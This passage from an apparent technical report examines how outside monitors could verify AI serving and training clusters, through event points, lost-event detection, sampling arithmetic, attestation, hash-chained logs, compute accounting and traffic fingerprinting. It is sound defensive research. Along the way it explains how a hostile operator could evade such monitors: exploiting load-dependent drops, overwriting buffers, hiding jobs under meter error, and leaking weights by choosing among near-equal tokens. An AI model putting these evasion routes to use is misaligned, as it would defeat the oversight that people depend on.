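Yu and colleagues tested dense models, which use all their weights for every token, of up to 14 billion parameters on at most four GPUs. The largest current models are far bigger, and many have experts spread over dozens of GPUs. The percentage overhead could well be smaller on these models, as it was for LMSM, but each forward pass also produces more activations and more streams to combine. Only vLLM-Lens has run on models close to that size, and it captures far less. LMSM does not yet support speculative decoding or models split over several GPUs.

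ProjectDMX calls DMI-Lib a research preview. It supports the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families, and training is on its list of future work. A HookPoint could probably go into a training run's forward pass with few changes. However, training software often discards activations to save memory and recomputes them during the backward pass, so a HookPoint might report the same activation twice. A monitor that counted events would have to detect the duplicates.

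None of the teams tested their system against an operator who wants to hide something. Zhang and colleagues did remove LMSM's capture from 384 requests and drop a single observation from 32 more, and the system withheld the replies to all of them. It detected the gaps because the capture operation also writes the current step number, which lets the GPU distinguish a new activation from one left over from the previous step. This check protects an operator from its own engine's optimisations. LMSM is designed on the assumption that the operator and everything it installs are trustworthy, and an operator who controlled the software could remove the check along with the capture.

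## Data volume, overload and lost events

An event takes a fraction of a microsecond to fire, but moving the data it carries can take much longer. For a monitor that needs activations, the bottleneck is usually the connection between the GPU and the host. When events produce data faster than it can be moved, either the model has to wait or the monitor loses some of the data.

### How much data activations produce

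If a monitor captures activations once per layer, the data rate is

rate = layers × width × bytes × tokens per second

Width is the number of activations per token at each layer, and bytes is the size of each one. For a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and two-byte activations that processes 10,000 tokens per second, this gives

80 × 8,192 × 2 × 10,000 ≈ 13 GB per second

GPUs in most servers connect to the host through PCIe. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection carries at most about 63 GB per second in each direction, and PCIe 4.0 carries half as much. The table compares full capture with smaller exports from the same model.

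| What leaves the GPU | Data rate | Data per day | Share of a PCIe 5.0 link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer | 13 GB/s | 1.1 PB | 21% |
| Activations from one layer | 164 MB/s | 14 TB | 0.26% |
| One 4-byte score per layer for each token | 3.2 MB/s | 276 GB | 0.005% |
| One 4-byte score for each token | 40 KB/s | 3.5 GB | Under 0.001% |

A server might reach 10,000 tokens per second by running 100 requests in a batch, with each decode step taking 10 ms. If one event point fired in each of 80 layers, the 80 events would take about 26 microseconds per step with the breakpoint method. Moving the step's 131 MB of activations over the link would take at least 2.1 ms, about 80 times as long.

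How much data extraction slows the model depends on whether the GPU has to wait for it. Hugging Face's built-in extraction hardly changes the computation, but the GPU waits for each transfer. Yu and colleagues found that it added 106.2% to the time of a prefill step on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. DMI-Lib added only 1.36% because it copies data while the GPU works.

That only works while the link has spare bandwidth. In the example, seven captures per layer, all of the same width, would produce 92 GB per second, more than the link can carry. Prefill can also run far above 10,000 tokens per second because it processes many tokens at once. A model this large would normally run on several GPUs, each with its own link, but more GPUs also process more tokens.

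Attention scores generate even more data because their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. An 8,000-token prompt has 32 million scores per head, so a model with 1,000 heads would produce 64 GB of two-byte scores.

Even a modest capture is much larger than the text it comes from. In the vLLM example from Schmitt-Ulms, capturing four layers for one prompt produced 268 MB. Capturing all 36 layers of that model would produce 2.4 GB, while the prompt's token identifiers fit in about 32 KB.

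An outside monitor then has to store the data or send it elsewhere. Full capture in the 80-layer example would exceed the capacity of a 100-gigabit network connection. Yu and colleagues kept their database in memory for their main tests, so the overheads they report exclude permanent storage. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, writing to disk made the run about 5% longer than it was with no database, but the test lasted less than seven minutes, so it is weak evidence about the overhead of storing months of data.

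### Blocking the model or dropping data

A buffer can absorb a short burst. If data enters at rate r_in and leaves at rate r_out, a buffer of size B fills in

t = B / (r_in − r_out)

With 92 GB per second entering and 63 leaving, DMI-Lib's 2 GB ring would fill in about 0.07 seconds. The software would then have to block the model until there is room or drop some of the data.

Yu and colleagues tested this by running only prefill, the phase that produces activations fastest. With a small set of HookPoints, DMI-Lib increased running time by 12.9% to 31.6%. With 325 HookPoints, including ones that captured attention scores, the increase was 574.9% to 725.9%. Larger rings only delayed the slowdown. PyTorch's module hooks increased running time by 807.0%, so DMI-Lib's more efficient design made little difference once the link was full.

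By default, DMI-Lib blocks when the ring is nearly full. It empties the ring before starting the next step, so the monitor receives everything but users wait. In its other mode, DMI-Lib drops whole requests from the capture. Before each step, the host lists the requests to keep, and the GPU copies only their activations. This cut the running time added by monitoring from 692.0% to 55.8%, which is still more than most operators would accept for a live service.

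Choosing fewer HookPoints beforehand worked better than dropping data. DMI-Lib's overhead ranged from 0.4% to 16.9% across the sets of HookPoints that Yu and colleagues tried. Choosing beforehand also fixes exactly what the monitor will not receive, whereas dropping depends on how busy the machine is.

Operating system security offers more evidence about ordinary host events. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested tools that record system calls so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. Linux's standard audit service, auditd, lost no events but slowed two test programs by factors of about five and eight. Two research tools, CamFlow and ProvBPF, dropped about 66% and 98% of events in a test that imitated a mail server. Sysdig, a widely used tool, lost over 95% in its worst case, with several processor cores busy. Most of the tests made system calls about as fast as the machine allows.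 Sysdig lost almost nothing in a test that compiled the Linux kernel, which makes relatively few system calls.

Linux also lets an administrator decide what happens when audit records overflow. According to the manual page *audit_set_failure(3)*, the kernel can skip the record silently, report it in the system log, or panic, which stops the machine. Reporting is the default, but *auditctl(8)* says that secure environments will probably want the panic setting. An AI operator is unlikely to let a monitor crash its servers, but a serving engine could stop admitting new requests until the monitor catches up.

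### Making each event cheaper to deliver

Sekar and colleagues found that much of the overhead came from delivering events, and that they could avoid most of it. On a 12-core machine, putting an event in the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that reads the buffer took another 2.9. Their own tool, eAudit, collects p events into a message before using the shared buffer, and wakes the reader once every w messages. The delivery time per event is then

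c = (0.8 + 2.9 / w) / p microseconds

This is 3.7 microseconds with p = 1 and w = 1, and about 0.01 microseconds with eAudit's settings of p = 100 and w = 8. eAudit lost no events in any of the tests, including one that made about 17 million system calls per second. Its smaller records also helped, averaging 17 bytes compared with 175 for sysdig. When Sekar and colleagues padded them to nearly sysdig's size, a 12-core test overwhelmed eAudit.

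Batching leaves more events waiting in memory, where a crash or an intruder could destroy them. With N processor cores, up to (N + w) × p events may be waiting, or 2,000 on the 12-core machine. eAudit therefore sends the most important events immediately, such as a program starting or a process gaining new privileges, and lets reads and writes wait. An AI monitor could do the same for rare events such as a checkpoint being written or a new set of weights being loaded.

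Overload should not be a problem for a monitor that only counts requests. Ten events per 10 ms step is 1,000 events per second, and Sekar and colleagues estimate that even a design without batching can handle hundreds of thousands per second. It is therefore reasonable to require that the monitor receive all of these events. They should have their own buffer, so that a large volume of activation or tensor-operation events cannot displace them.

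### How eBPF reports lost events

eBPF programs usually send events to the monitor through one of two kinds of buffer. The older perf buffer gives each processor core its own space, and the ring buffer, available since Linux 5.8, shares one space among all cores. Neither blocks the monitored program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, an eBPF program has to reserve space for each event, and the reservation fails if the buffer is full.

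With the perf buffer, the libbpf library can call a function in the monitor to report how many events were lost. The ring buffer has no such function, so the eBPF program has to count failed reservations itself. Nakryiko's *BPF ring buffer* (2020) explains that leaving this function out reduces contention between cores, and that when events are lost, "there is rarely much one can do about that, beyond just reporting this".

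The perf buffer may also fail to report lost events. In *Perf buffer lost events not reaching callback*, Strahilevitz described cases where sending an event failed because the buffer was full, but the function that reports losses never ran. His team discovered the losses only because they had added a separate counter. This is one developer's account and the cause is unclear, but it is a good reason for a monitor to keep its own count.

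The ring buffer keeps two running positions, one for data reserved and one for data read. The difference between them measures how far the reader has fallen behind, but it does not count lost events, because a failed reservation advances neither position.

Sequence numbers are a better solution. The eBPF program increments a counter for each event and includes the value in the event. If the monitor receives events 1, 2, 3 and 7, it can detect that three are missing and estimate when they occurred. The program has to assign the number before it tries to reserve buffer space, because otherwise lost events would leave no gap in the numbers. With perf buffers, events from different cores can arrive out of order, so the monitor should wait briefly before treating a gap as a loss.

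A gap appears only when a later event arrives, so the monitor cannot detect the loss of the day's last events from gaps alone. The program can reveal such losses by sending the current event total at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. A separate drop count for each type of event is also useful, because losing 5,000 reports of matrix multiplications matters much less than losing 5,000 reports of requests.

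In October 2025, Xu's patch *Add overwrite mode for BPF ring buffer* proposed another way to handle a full buffer, which is to replace the oldest events with new ones. This suits an engineer diagnosing a crash, who mainly wants to know what happened just before it. But in oversight, someone could erase the record of an event by generating enough harmless events to overwrite it before the monitor reads the buffer.

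### When load decides what is lost

An engineer looking for a slow function can usually tolerate random losses, because the remaining events still show roughly which functions take the most time. For an independent monitor, the number of lost events matters less than whether anyone could influence which ones are lost.

Suppose a serving engine admits a million requests, and sequence numbers show that 10,000 admission events never arrived. The other 990,000 all have a matching classifier result, so the monitor has direct evidence that the classifier ran on 99% of requests. Random losses would support a much stronger conclusion. If each event independently had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance that three unclassified requests all had their admission events lost would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

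But if events are lost only when the machine is busy, that calculation doesn't work. An operator could send the unclassified requests at the busiest time of day, or deliberately create the load. Sekar and colleagues describe the same risk from intruders, who may attack during a period of high load or cause high load by generating ordinary-looking work. The monitor should then treat all 10,000 requests as unknown. It could also ask the operator for other records of them, or compare the times of the gaps with independent measurements of load.

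DMI-Lib's two rules for dropping requests under load can create gaps in monitoring that an attacker or operator could exploit. One rule drops the newest requests in the batch first, so that the monitor keeps complete records of those about to finish. New requests are usually in prefill, so the monitor could lose the activations for their prompts, which is where an activation probe would look for signs of an attack. The other rule gives priority to requests that match a pattern, such as an opening phrase. If the operator writes the pattern, they also decide which requests the monitor loses. Dropping requests at random would leave fewer complete records but make the losses much harder to exploit.

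### The arithmetic of sampling

A monitor can avoid overload by recording only a random sample from the start. If it keeps each event independently with probability p, the chance of missing all k events in a pattern is

P(miss all) = (1 − p)^k

PyTorch's example of a sampled hook uses a 1% rate. At that rate, sampling misses every event in a 100-event pattern about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

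| Events in the pattern | 0.1% sample | 1% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

*Chance of missing every event in the pattern*

A monitor may need to see more than one event to recognise a pattern. If it needs at least two of the 100 events, a 1% sample captures too few 74% of the time.

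Random sampling works well for detecting frequent violations. If 10,000 out of a million requests skip the classifier, a 1% sample would contain about 100 of them and would almost certainly include at least one. If only 50 skip it, the sample misses them all about 60% of the time. A clean sample therefore puts an upper limit on how common violations could be, but cannot rule them out. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen requests skipped the classifier, the true rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 requests in a million, at 95% confidence.

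For this check, the monitor has to sample whole requests. If the engine and the classifier each reported a random 1% of their events, the monitor would receive both events for only one request in 10,000, and most of the sampled requests would wrongly appear unclassified. Instead, both programs can hash the shared request identifier and report only events from requests whose hashes fall in the lowest 1% of possible values.

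A monitor that samples by request keeps or loses all the events in a request together, so events are no longer sampled independently. At a 1% sampling rate, a pattern of 100 events has a 37% chance of going unseen if each event is in a different request, and a 99% chance if they are all in the same request.

Independence also fails when the monitor samples at a regular interval. If every decode step has exactly 1,000 tensor operations and the monitor records every hundredth one, it records the same ten operations in every step and misses the other 990. Losing events during bursts has a similar effect, because a whole pattern may fall within one burst.

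The formula also assumes that nobody can predict the sample. An operator who knows which hashes the monitor keeps can treat the other 99% of requests differently. A secret sampling key helps against users, but not against an operator who controls the machine where the key is stored. It is safer to keep everything for a while and let the monitor choose the sample afterwards. This is practical for request events, which are small, but one hour of full activations from the 80-layer model would take up 47 TB.

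### Exporting scores instead of activations

Running an activation probe on the GPU and exporting only its scores solves most of the volume problem. In the example, exporting one score per layer for each token cuts the data rate from 13 GB per second to about 3 MB per second, a factor of about 4,000. The monitor then doesn't need to drop or sample anything.

The disadvantage of storing only the scores is that the monitor cannot re-examine the evidence. If the activation probe turns out to react to the word "emergency" instead of real danger, the monitor cannot correct the stored scores. It also cannot look for a type of misuse that nobody had thought of when the probe was trained, which investigators often need to do after an incident.

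Some of this flexibility takes little storage to keep. A monitor that stores a score for every token, instead of one for the whole request, uses 3.5 GB per day and can later change the rule that combines the scores. In Google DeepMind's tests, an activation probe that averaged token scores missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. With the token scores stored, a monitor could go back and look for short runs of high scores, although the scores would still depend on the probe's original weights.

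A monitor can also work from stored tokens and recompute the activations when needed. An 8,000-token prompt takes about 32 KB, and one prefill pass through the same model reproduces its activations, apart from small rounding differences. This also works for a reply, because its tokens are already known. However, the monitor needs the exact weights that were in use, and someone has to keep the users' text. Recomputing the activations also doesn't prove that the engine used those weights at the time.

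A compromise would be to send one layer's activations to the host for every request and discard most of them there. At 164 MB per second, the host could hold ten minutes of data in about 100 GB of memory. It would then save the activations for every flagged request and a random 1% of the others. If about 1% of traffic were flagged, the host would save roughly 3 MB per second, the same rate as exporting a score from every layer. The host would have to select requests after the transfer because DMI-Lib's existing rules select them before each step, when their scores do not yet exist.

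## Whether the event stream is complete and genuine

An event stream can be misleading even if every event reaches the monitor. Some work may never pass an event point, a problem that Linux kernel developers have long experience with. An operator who controls the software can also make it report false events, and detecting them requires evidence from the hardware or from outside the machine.

### How researchers checked Linux Security Modules

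In the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework, the kernel calls a security module before each protected operation to check whether it is allowed. The framework is meant to provide complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that this check always runs. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards counted 216 of these checks in Linux 2.4.16 (*Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, 2002). Developers had placed them by hand throughout the source code.

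If the checks were at the system call boundary, which every request from a program has to cross, it would be easy to show that none were missing. But the kernel would then check a file's name or number before looking up the file, and an attacker could swap the file between the check and the lookup. Checks deeper in the kernel can examine the file itself, but many functions there can reach protected data, so someone has to show that every path to it includes a check.

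Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, tested this with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. They first chose the types of data that need protection, such as files, sockets and shared memory. A modified compiler and a set of scripts then labelled the code in three steps:

1. Each new variable of a protected type received the label "unchecked".
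2. Each function that read or changed protected data received a rule that it accepts only "checked" variables.
3. After each call to the security module, a new variable labelled "checked" replaced the original.

CQUAL, a tool that tracks such labels through a program, reported an error wherever an unchecked variable could reach a function that required a checked one.

It reported 524 errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that need no permission because they only initialise data or count how many programs are using it. Excluding these functions left 126 errors for people to examine.

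One error was a vulnerability in file locking. A program could open its own file and a second file that it may only read, then request a lock on the first. After the security module approves the request, the kernel looks the file up again by its number instead of using the file it has just checked. If another thread has reassigned that number to the second file in the meantime, the kernel locks the second file. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack and posted a patch, which later kernels included. Counting events would not have revealed this problem, because the check ran exactly once per request, but on the wrong file.

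The analysis also found operations with no check. An ordinary read triggers a check every time, but a program that has mapped a file into memory can keep reading it without a check, even after an administrator changes the file's permissions. LSM's developers considered the repeated check optional, so they documented the difference and didn't change the code. So whether mediation is complete depends partly on which operations people decide to protect.

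A runtime tool, Vali, found other missing checks. It records which checks accompany each operation while test programs run and looks for inconsistencies. Jaeger and colleagues report that it found five significant anomalies, four of which were bugs that have since been fixed. In one, a program could clear a file's recorded owner without the usual check.

Vali can examine only the code paths that its test programs run, and an ordinary test program would not swap a file halfway through a request. Static analysis covers far more paths but raises many false alarms. This version also ignored global variables and could miss data taken from inside a larger structure.

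Any change to the kernel can create a new path around a check. Jaeger and colleagues therefore proposed repeating the static analysis with every kernel build, which would add about ten minutes. Developers would need to examine only new errors and changes to functions previously judged safe.

### The same test for AI software

Someone applying this method to a serving engine would first have to decide which operations matter, such as loading weights, starting prefill and returning an answer. The analysis could then label every incoming prompt "unchecked" and require a "checked" prompt at the function that starts prefill. The analysis would be harder in Python than in C, because a Python program can replace its own functions while it runs.

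A bug like the file-locking one could easily occur here. Suppose the engine sends a prompt to the safety classifier, then fetches the prompt again by its identifier when the model is ready. If other software adds a retrieved document to the prompt in between, the classifier and the model will process different text, but their events will carry the same identifier. The monitor could detect this if each event included a hash of the text processed.

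Engines can launch custom GPU programs without going through PyTorch's dispatcher, so an event point in the dispatcher would miss them. An event point in the GPU driver would be much harder to avoid, because the host normally submits all GPU work through the driver. Like the system call boundary, the driver has less context, so it can report that a program ran but not which user's request it served. A monitor could use event points at both levels and investigate GPU work that has no matching event in the engine.

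Even a perfect analysis of one serving engine doesn't cover a second engine that loads the same weights. LSM could help, because its checks apply to any process that opens the weights file or the device files that give programs access to the GPU. A new version of the framework also needs a new analysis, and so does a new kernel.

Event points cannot reveal work on a machine the monitor does not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from showing that no undeclared work exists. The second task includes accounting for all use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. To find hidden computing power, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking AI chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Few companies make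 the chips, and advances in distributed training could let many small sites work together as one large one.

### What attestation proves

Attestation can reveal that an operator has replaced the approved build with one that reports false events. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the basic method, which in practice usually works like this:

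1. A security module in the device holds a private key. The monitor receives the matching public key in advance.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads, beginning with the firmware.
3. The monitor sends a random number. The module signs this number together with the hashes, so the operator cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The monitor verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of a build it has reviewed.

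If everything matches, a device holding that key loaded the reviewed build, including its event points. The monitor also needs to confirm that the build came from the source code it reviewed, ideally by compiling that code and getting an identical file.

Attestation does not show that the build's event points cover everything, which requires the analysis described above. It also doesn't cover scripts, plug-ins or settings that the program reads later, unless the hashes include them. In vLLM, for example, a setting on each request determines whether the engine saves the reply's activations. Someone can also exploit a bug to alter the program in memory after it loads.

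The most serious gap is that attestation covers only the machines in the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could report selectively if the verifier does not know which devices make up the cluster. In the million-request example, the operator could send 10,000 requests to a server outside the scheme, and the reports from every attested server would still be accurate.

The method also fails if someone extracts the private key, and an operator with physical possession of the chip has plenty of time to try. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a secure area inside the processor. He concludes that attestation of AI workloads still needs research before governments can rely on it. One of his reasons is that confidential computing on GPUs, which isolates a workload from the machine's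 owner, does not yet support jobs that span several GPUs. He takes this from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), who added in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support such jobs, so the limitation may be out of date.

Confidential computing could also make monitoring harder by blocking the GPU's hardware counters. A monitor could use these counters to check an operator's claims, but someone could also use them to spy on a confidential workload, so designers have good reason to block them in confidential mode. Before relying on both attestation and hardware counters, a monitor should test whether the counters still work in confidential mode on the operator's exact GPU and driver version.

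### Hash-chained logs

Attestation concerns the software that produces events, whereas an append-only log protects events after the software has reported them. Such a log accepts new entries but lets nobody change old ones unnoticed. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash for each event also depends on the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new event and H is a cryptographic hash function. If the operator changes or deletes event 500, hash 500 changes, and so does every hash after it. A monitor that already holds a later hash can detect the difference when it receives the full log. The operator can therefore keep the log on its own machines and send the monitor only the latest hash, which is usually 32 bytes.

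The operator can still rewrite any events recorded since it last sent a hash, which is up to a minute's worth if it sends one every minute. It could also keep two versions of the log and show one to a regulator and the other to an outside evaluator. They would discover this only by comparing their hashes.

A hash chain preserves false events as reliably as true ones. If 10,000 out of one million requests never produced an event, the events from the other 990,000 would still form a valid chain. The main benefit is that the operator has to commit to its account before it learns which events an investigator will ask about.

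### Accounting for GPU time

Compute accounting can detect missing work without relying on the software's event points. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of how it used its chips, and a verifier checks the entries. The data centre must then show that the remaining chip-hours would not have been enough to break the rules.

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 GPUs runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. The operator secretly fine-tunes a model and leaves this work out of the event stream.

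| Use | Actual GPU-hours | GPU-hours in the event stream |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 4.0 million | 4.0 million |
| Serving customers | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Secret fine-tuning | 0.8 million | None |
| Idle | 0.2 million | 1.0 million |

The event stream is internally consistent, and every event in it is true. But power meters show that the GPUs were busy for about 7.0 million hours, while the declared work accounts for only 6.2 million. The operator has to explain the other 0.8 million.

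A secret job could go unnoticed if it is smaller than the meters' error. If that error is 5%, or 350,000 GPU-hours, and each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the hidden job could use up to about 5 × 10²³ operations. This is a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An operator could reach that threshold by hiding this amount in each of 20 clusters, or in one cluster every month for 20 months.

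An error of 5% may also be optimistic. Baker and colleagues say that estimating a workload's power use is an open problem, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

### Re-running a sample

The operator in this example could hide the gap by claiming that serving customers took 3.0 million GPU-hours instead of the actual 2.2 million. A verifier can test this claim by re-running a random sample of the requests and measuring how much computing they need. If the total estimated from the sample is near 2.2 million GPU-hours, the gap reappears.

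Re-running can also show whether the declared model produced the declared answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many requests the cluster handles, which makes the method practical for large services.

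For training, the operator can keep its checkpoints and record which data it used between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Ansari traces this idea to a method called proof-of-learning and rates it as needing further research.

Rounding differences between batches can keep a re-run from matching the original exactly. Cankaya and colleagues point out that inference can already be bit-for-bit identical if the hardware, software and batch size are the same. The operator would have to log the batch composition, software versions, division of work between GPUs and random seeds. Event points in the serving engine could easily report these values, so better event points would also make re-runs more reliable.

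An operator could still pad its declared jobs with useless computation, which the verifier would repeat when re-running them. Baker and colleagues regard detecting code and data built to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. Re-running also needs a computer that both sides trust with confidential models and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A verifier who samples only from the operator's list of jobs will miss any job the operator left out.

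### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues address that last problem by recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so the operator no longer decides which records are available for sampling. The verifier stores only hashes of the traffic, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later choose any hash and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work.

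The proposed device sits on every connection into and out of the cluster, ideally at a point where traffic is unencrypted. It has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic, but it must not let the verifier read the operator's data. A packet on its way out would go through these steps:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers and padding.
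2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the operator cannot send a message by varying the gaps between them.
3. A second processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
4. The hashes go to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The operator controls the timing on this fibre, so the verifier's equipment cannot leak data through it.

Some header fields need random values for security, and whoever chose those values could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

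Each side can check the other's equipment, so the design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a fibre without any software. The operator can use this copy to confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes, and the verifier can use it to confirm that the operator has not altered them. A splitter is also far simpler to inspect than a modern processor, which fits Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyze fully.

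Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They cite existing network equipment that does similar work at full speed, so the speed gap seems less worrying than the information that could still leak out.

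Most of the remaining leakage comes from the model's answers. Because a re-run has to tolerate small differences, an operator could encode a message by choosing between nearly equal tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls every output. Making inference fully reproducible would remove most of this channel. By comparison, faking hardware failures to send a message would leak only about 1 kilobit per day.

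In the example with secret fine-tuning, the chance of detection depends on what the operator does with the new model. If the new model answers 0.1% of customer requests, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding an answer that the declared model would not have produced.

If the operator instead copies the model's 140 GB of weights out of the cluster once, random checks are much less likely to detect it. At 2,000 tokens per second and about 200 bytes of traffic per token, serving customers would produce about 3.2 PB in the month. The weights would make up only 0.004% of that, so 3,200 checks of equal-sized records would have about a 13% chance of finding them. The verifier would need about 68,000 checks for a 95% chance. The operator would also have to store all 3.2 PB, along with the incoming traffic, for as long as the verifier might ask for it.

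Fingerprinting can detect the results of secret work only when they leave the cluster, so it would miss a model that an operator trained and kept inside. For this reason, Cankaya and colleagues want separate checks on how the chips are used. Their design also assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other connection, including radio signals and messages sent through the power line.

### Cooperative labs and rival states

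Software event points make the most sense when the operator wants the monitoring to work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to verify the layout of a friendly operator's cluster may be to use its existing management software, which already reports detailed information. They doubt that the same software could enforce rules on a hostile operator, because tampering might be easy. The same reasoning applies to event points in a serving engine. These event points can expose accidents, forgotten code paths and broken safety checks, which are risks even in a well-meaning lab.

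Rival states must each assume that the other will cheat if it can. Cankaya and colleagues argue that even special security chips are hard for both sides to trust, citing a review of chip manufacturing that found no single technique can give enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could insert a hidden circuit during design or manufacture, and no software update could remove it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want evidence that does not depend on any processor both sides must trust.

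Petrie and colleagues propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or group of chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would inspect the data and instructions passing between the chips and the outside world, and sign statements about them. For example, it could confirm that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

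Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, followed by another four years before enough chips have them. Baker and colleagues say some external network monitors could be added to existing chips, so they could arrive sooner.

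The fingerprinting proposal still requires some trust, because both sides must accept the physical inspections and the facility that re-runs the work. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that this facility could use hardware neither side trusts, if similar network taps control what leaves it. This seems a more realistic basis for agreement than asking one state to trust the other's chips, but it has not been tested.

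For domestic oversight, Ansari recommends starting with the counters already in GPUs where companies cooperate, and reserving enclosed processors for international agreements. He considers the existing counters the weakest option against a hostile operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

External records would also help the evaluator check whether a safety classifier ran on every request. The operator would have to supply the data behind the recorded traffic, which would include the 10,000 missing requests if they came from outside the data centre. A trusted facility could count the requests and compare the total with the engine's events. The traffic alone would not show whether the classifier had run, particularly on harmless requests that it would have allowed anyway. Requests from staff or software inside the data centre would not cross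 its boundary, so the evaluator would still need event points to count them.

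## Who may attach a monitor and what it may see

Attaching a monitor to an event point usually requires administrator rights on the machine or permission to run code inside the program. Either gives the monitor access to much more than the events it needs, which makes it a security risk itself. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators in late 2026, but most of the terms announced so far concern records, models and conversations with staff, not live events.

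### Administrator rights

Linux divides an administrator's powers into capabilities that it can grant separately. According to eBPF Docs' *BPF Token*, a process needs two of them to load a tracing program, CAP_BPF for eBPF in general and CAP_PERFMON for performance monitoring. Before Linux 5.8 introduced these two, tracers needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which permits so many operations that Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* suggests calling it "the new root". Some tools still require it, including bpfman, a program that manages eBPF programs, which needs it to attach to functions in ordinary software, according to bpfman's *Linux Capabilities*. A monitor with CAP_SYS_ADMIN could use eBPF to write to the serving engine's memory and so change the service it is supposed to watch.

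Even the two narrower capabilities let a tracing program read any process's memory. An evaluator may want only request identifiers, but with these rights its eBPF program could also read the prompts or another program's encryption keys. Nakryiko (2023) explained in *BPF token* that the kernel cannot restrict these reads to one container, the isolated environment in which operators usually run each service. Linux therefore does not let a process load tracing programs if it holds the two capabilities only inside its own container.

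Since Linux 6.9, a privileged program, such as a container manager, can delegate some of these rights to an ordinary process by giving it a BPF token. The token can limit which eBPF commands and which types of program, data structure and attachment the process may use, but these limits don't restrict it to one event point or one program's memory. Nakryiko intended the token for software that the operator already trusts, perhaps because someone has signed or reviewed the code. He also suggested combining it with Linux Security Modules for finer control. An operator could use a security module to accept only eBPF programs that it has reviewed.

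This could work well for counting requests. The monitor would write a short eBPF program that reads two arguments, the operator would review it, and the monitor's staff would receive only its output. Both sides could check a program of a few dozen lines completely, which would meet Anderson's size requirement. The monitor would still need attestation to know that the operator had loaded the reviewed program.

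Hooks inside the process are harder to restrict. PyTorch's dispatcher hooks, Python's audit hooks and NCCL plugins run with the full rights of the program that loads them. A dispatcher hook can copy the model's weights from the GPU or alter a tensor before the model uses it, and Linux capabilities don't prevent either. An operator that loads an outsider's library must therefore trust that library as much as its own code. It would be safer for the framework to write a fixed set of values to a buffer and let the monitor read only the buffer. This is another reason to prefer built-in event points.

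### What the events expose

Even from a count of requests, an outsider can tell how much business the operator is doing. Token identifiers reveal whole conversations. Events from tensor operations reveal the model's design. For example, multiplication by an 8,192 by 28,672 matrix shows the width of the layers, and the number of such multiplications in one decode step shows roughly how many layers there are. Training events can contain the learning rate, data file names and the number of GPUs, all of which could help a competitor.

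Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute and training. A detailed event stream from a training run would contain a lot of both.

Ansari points out that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

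### Recovering prompts from activations

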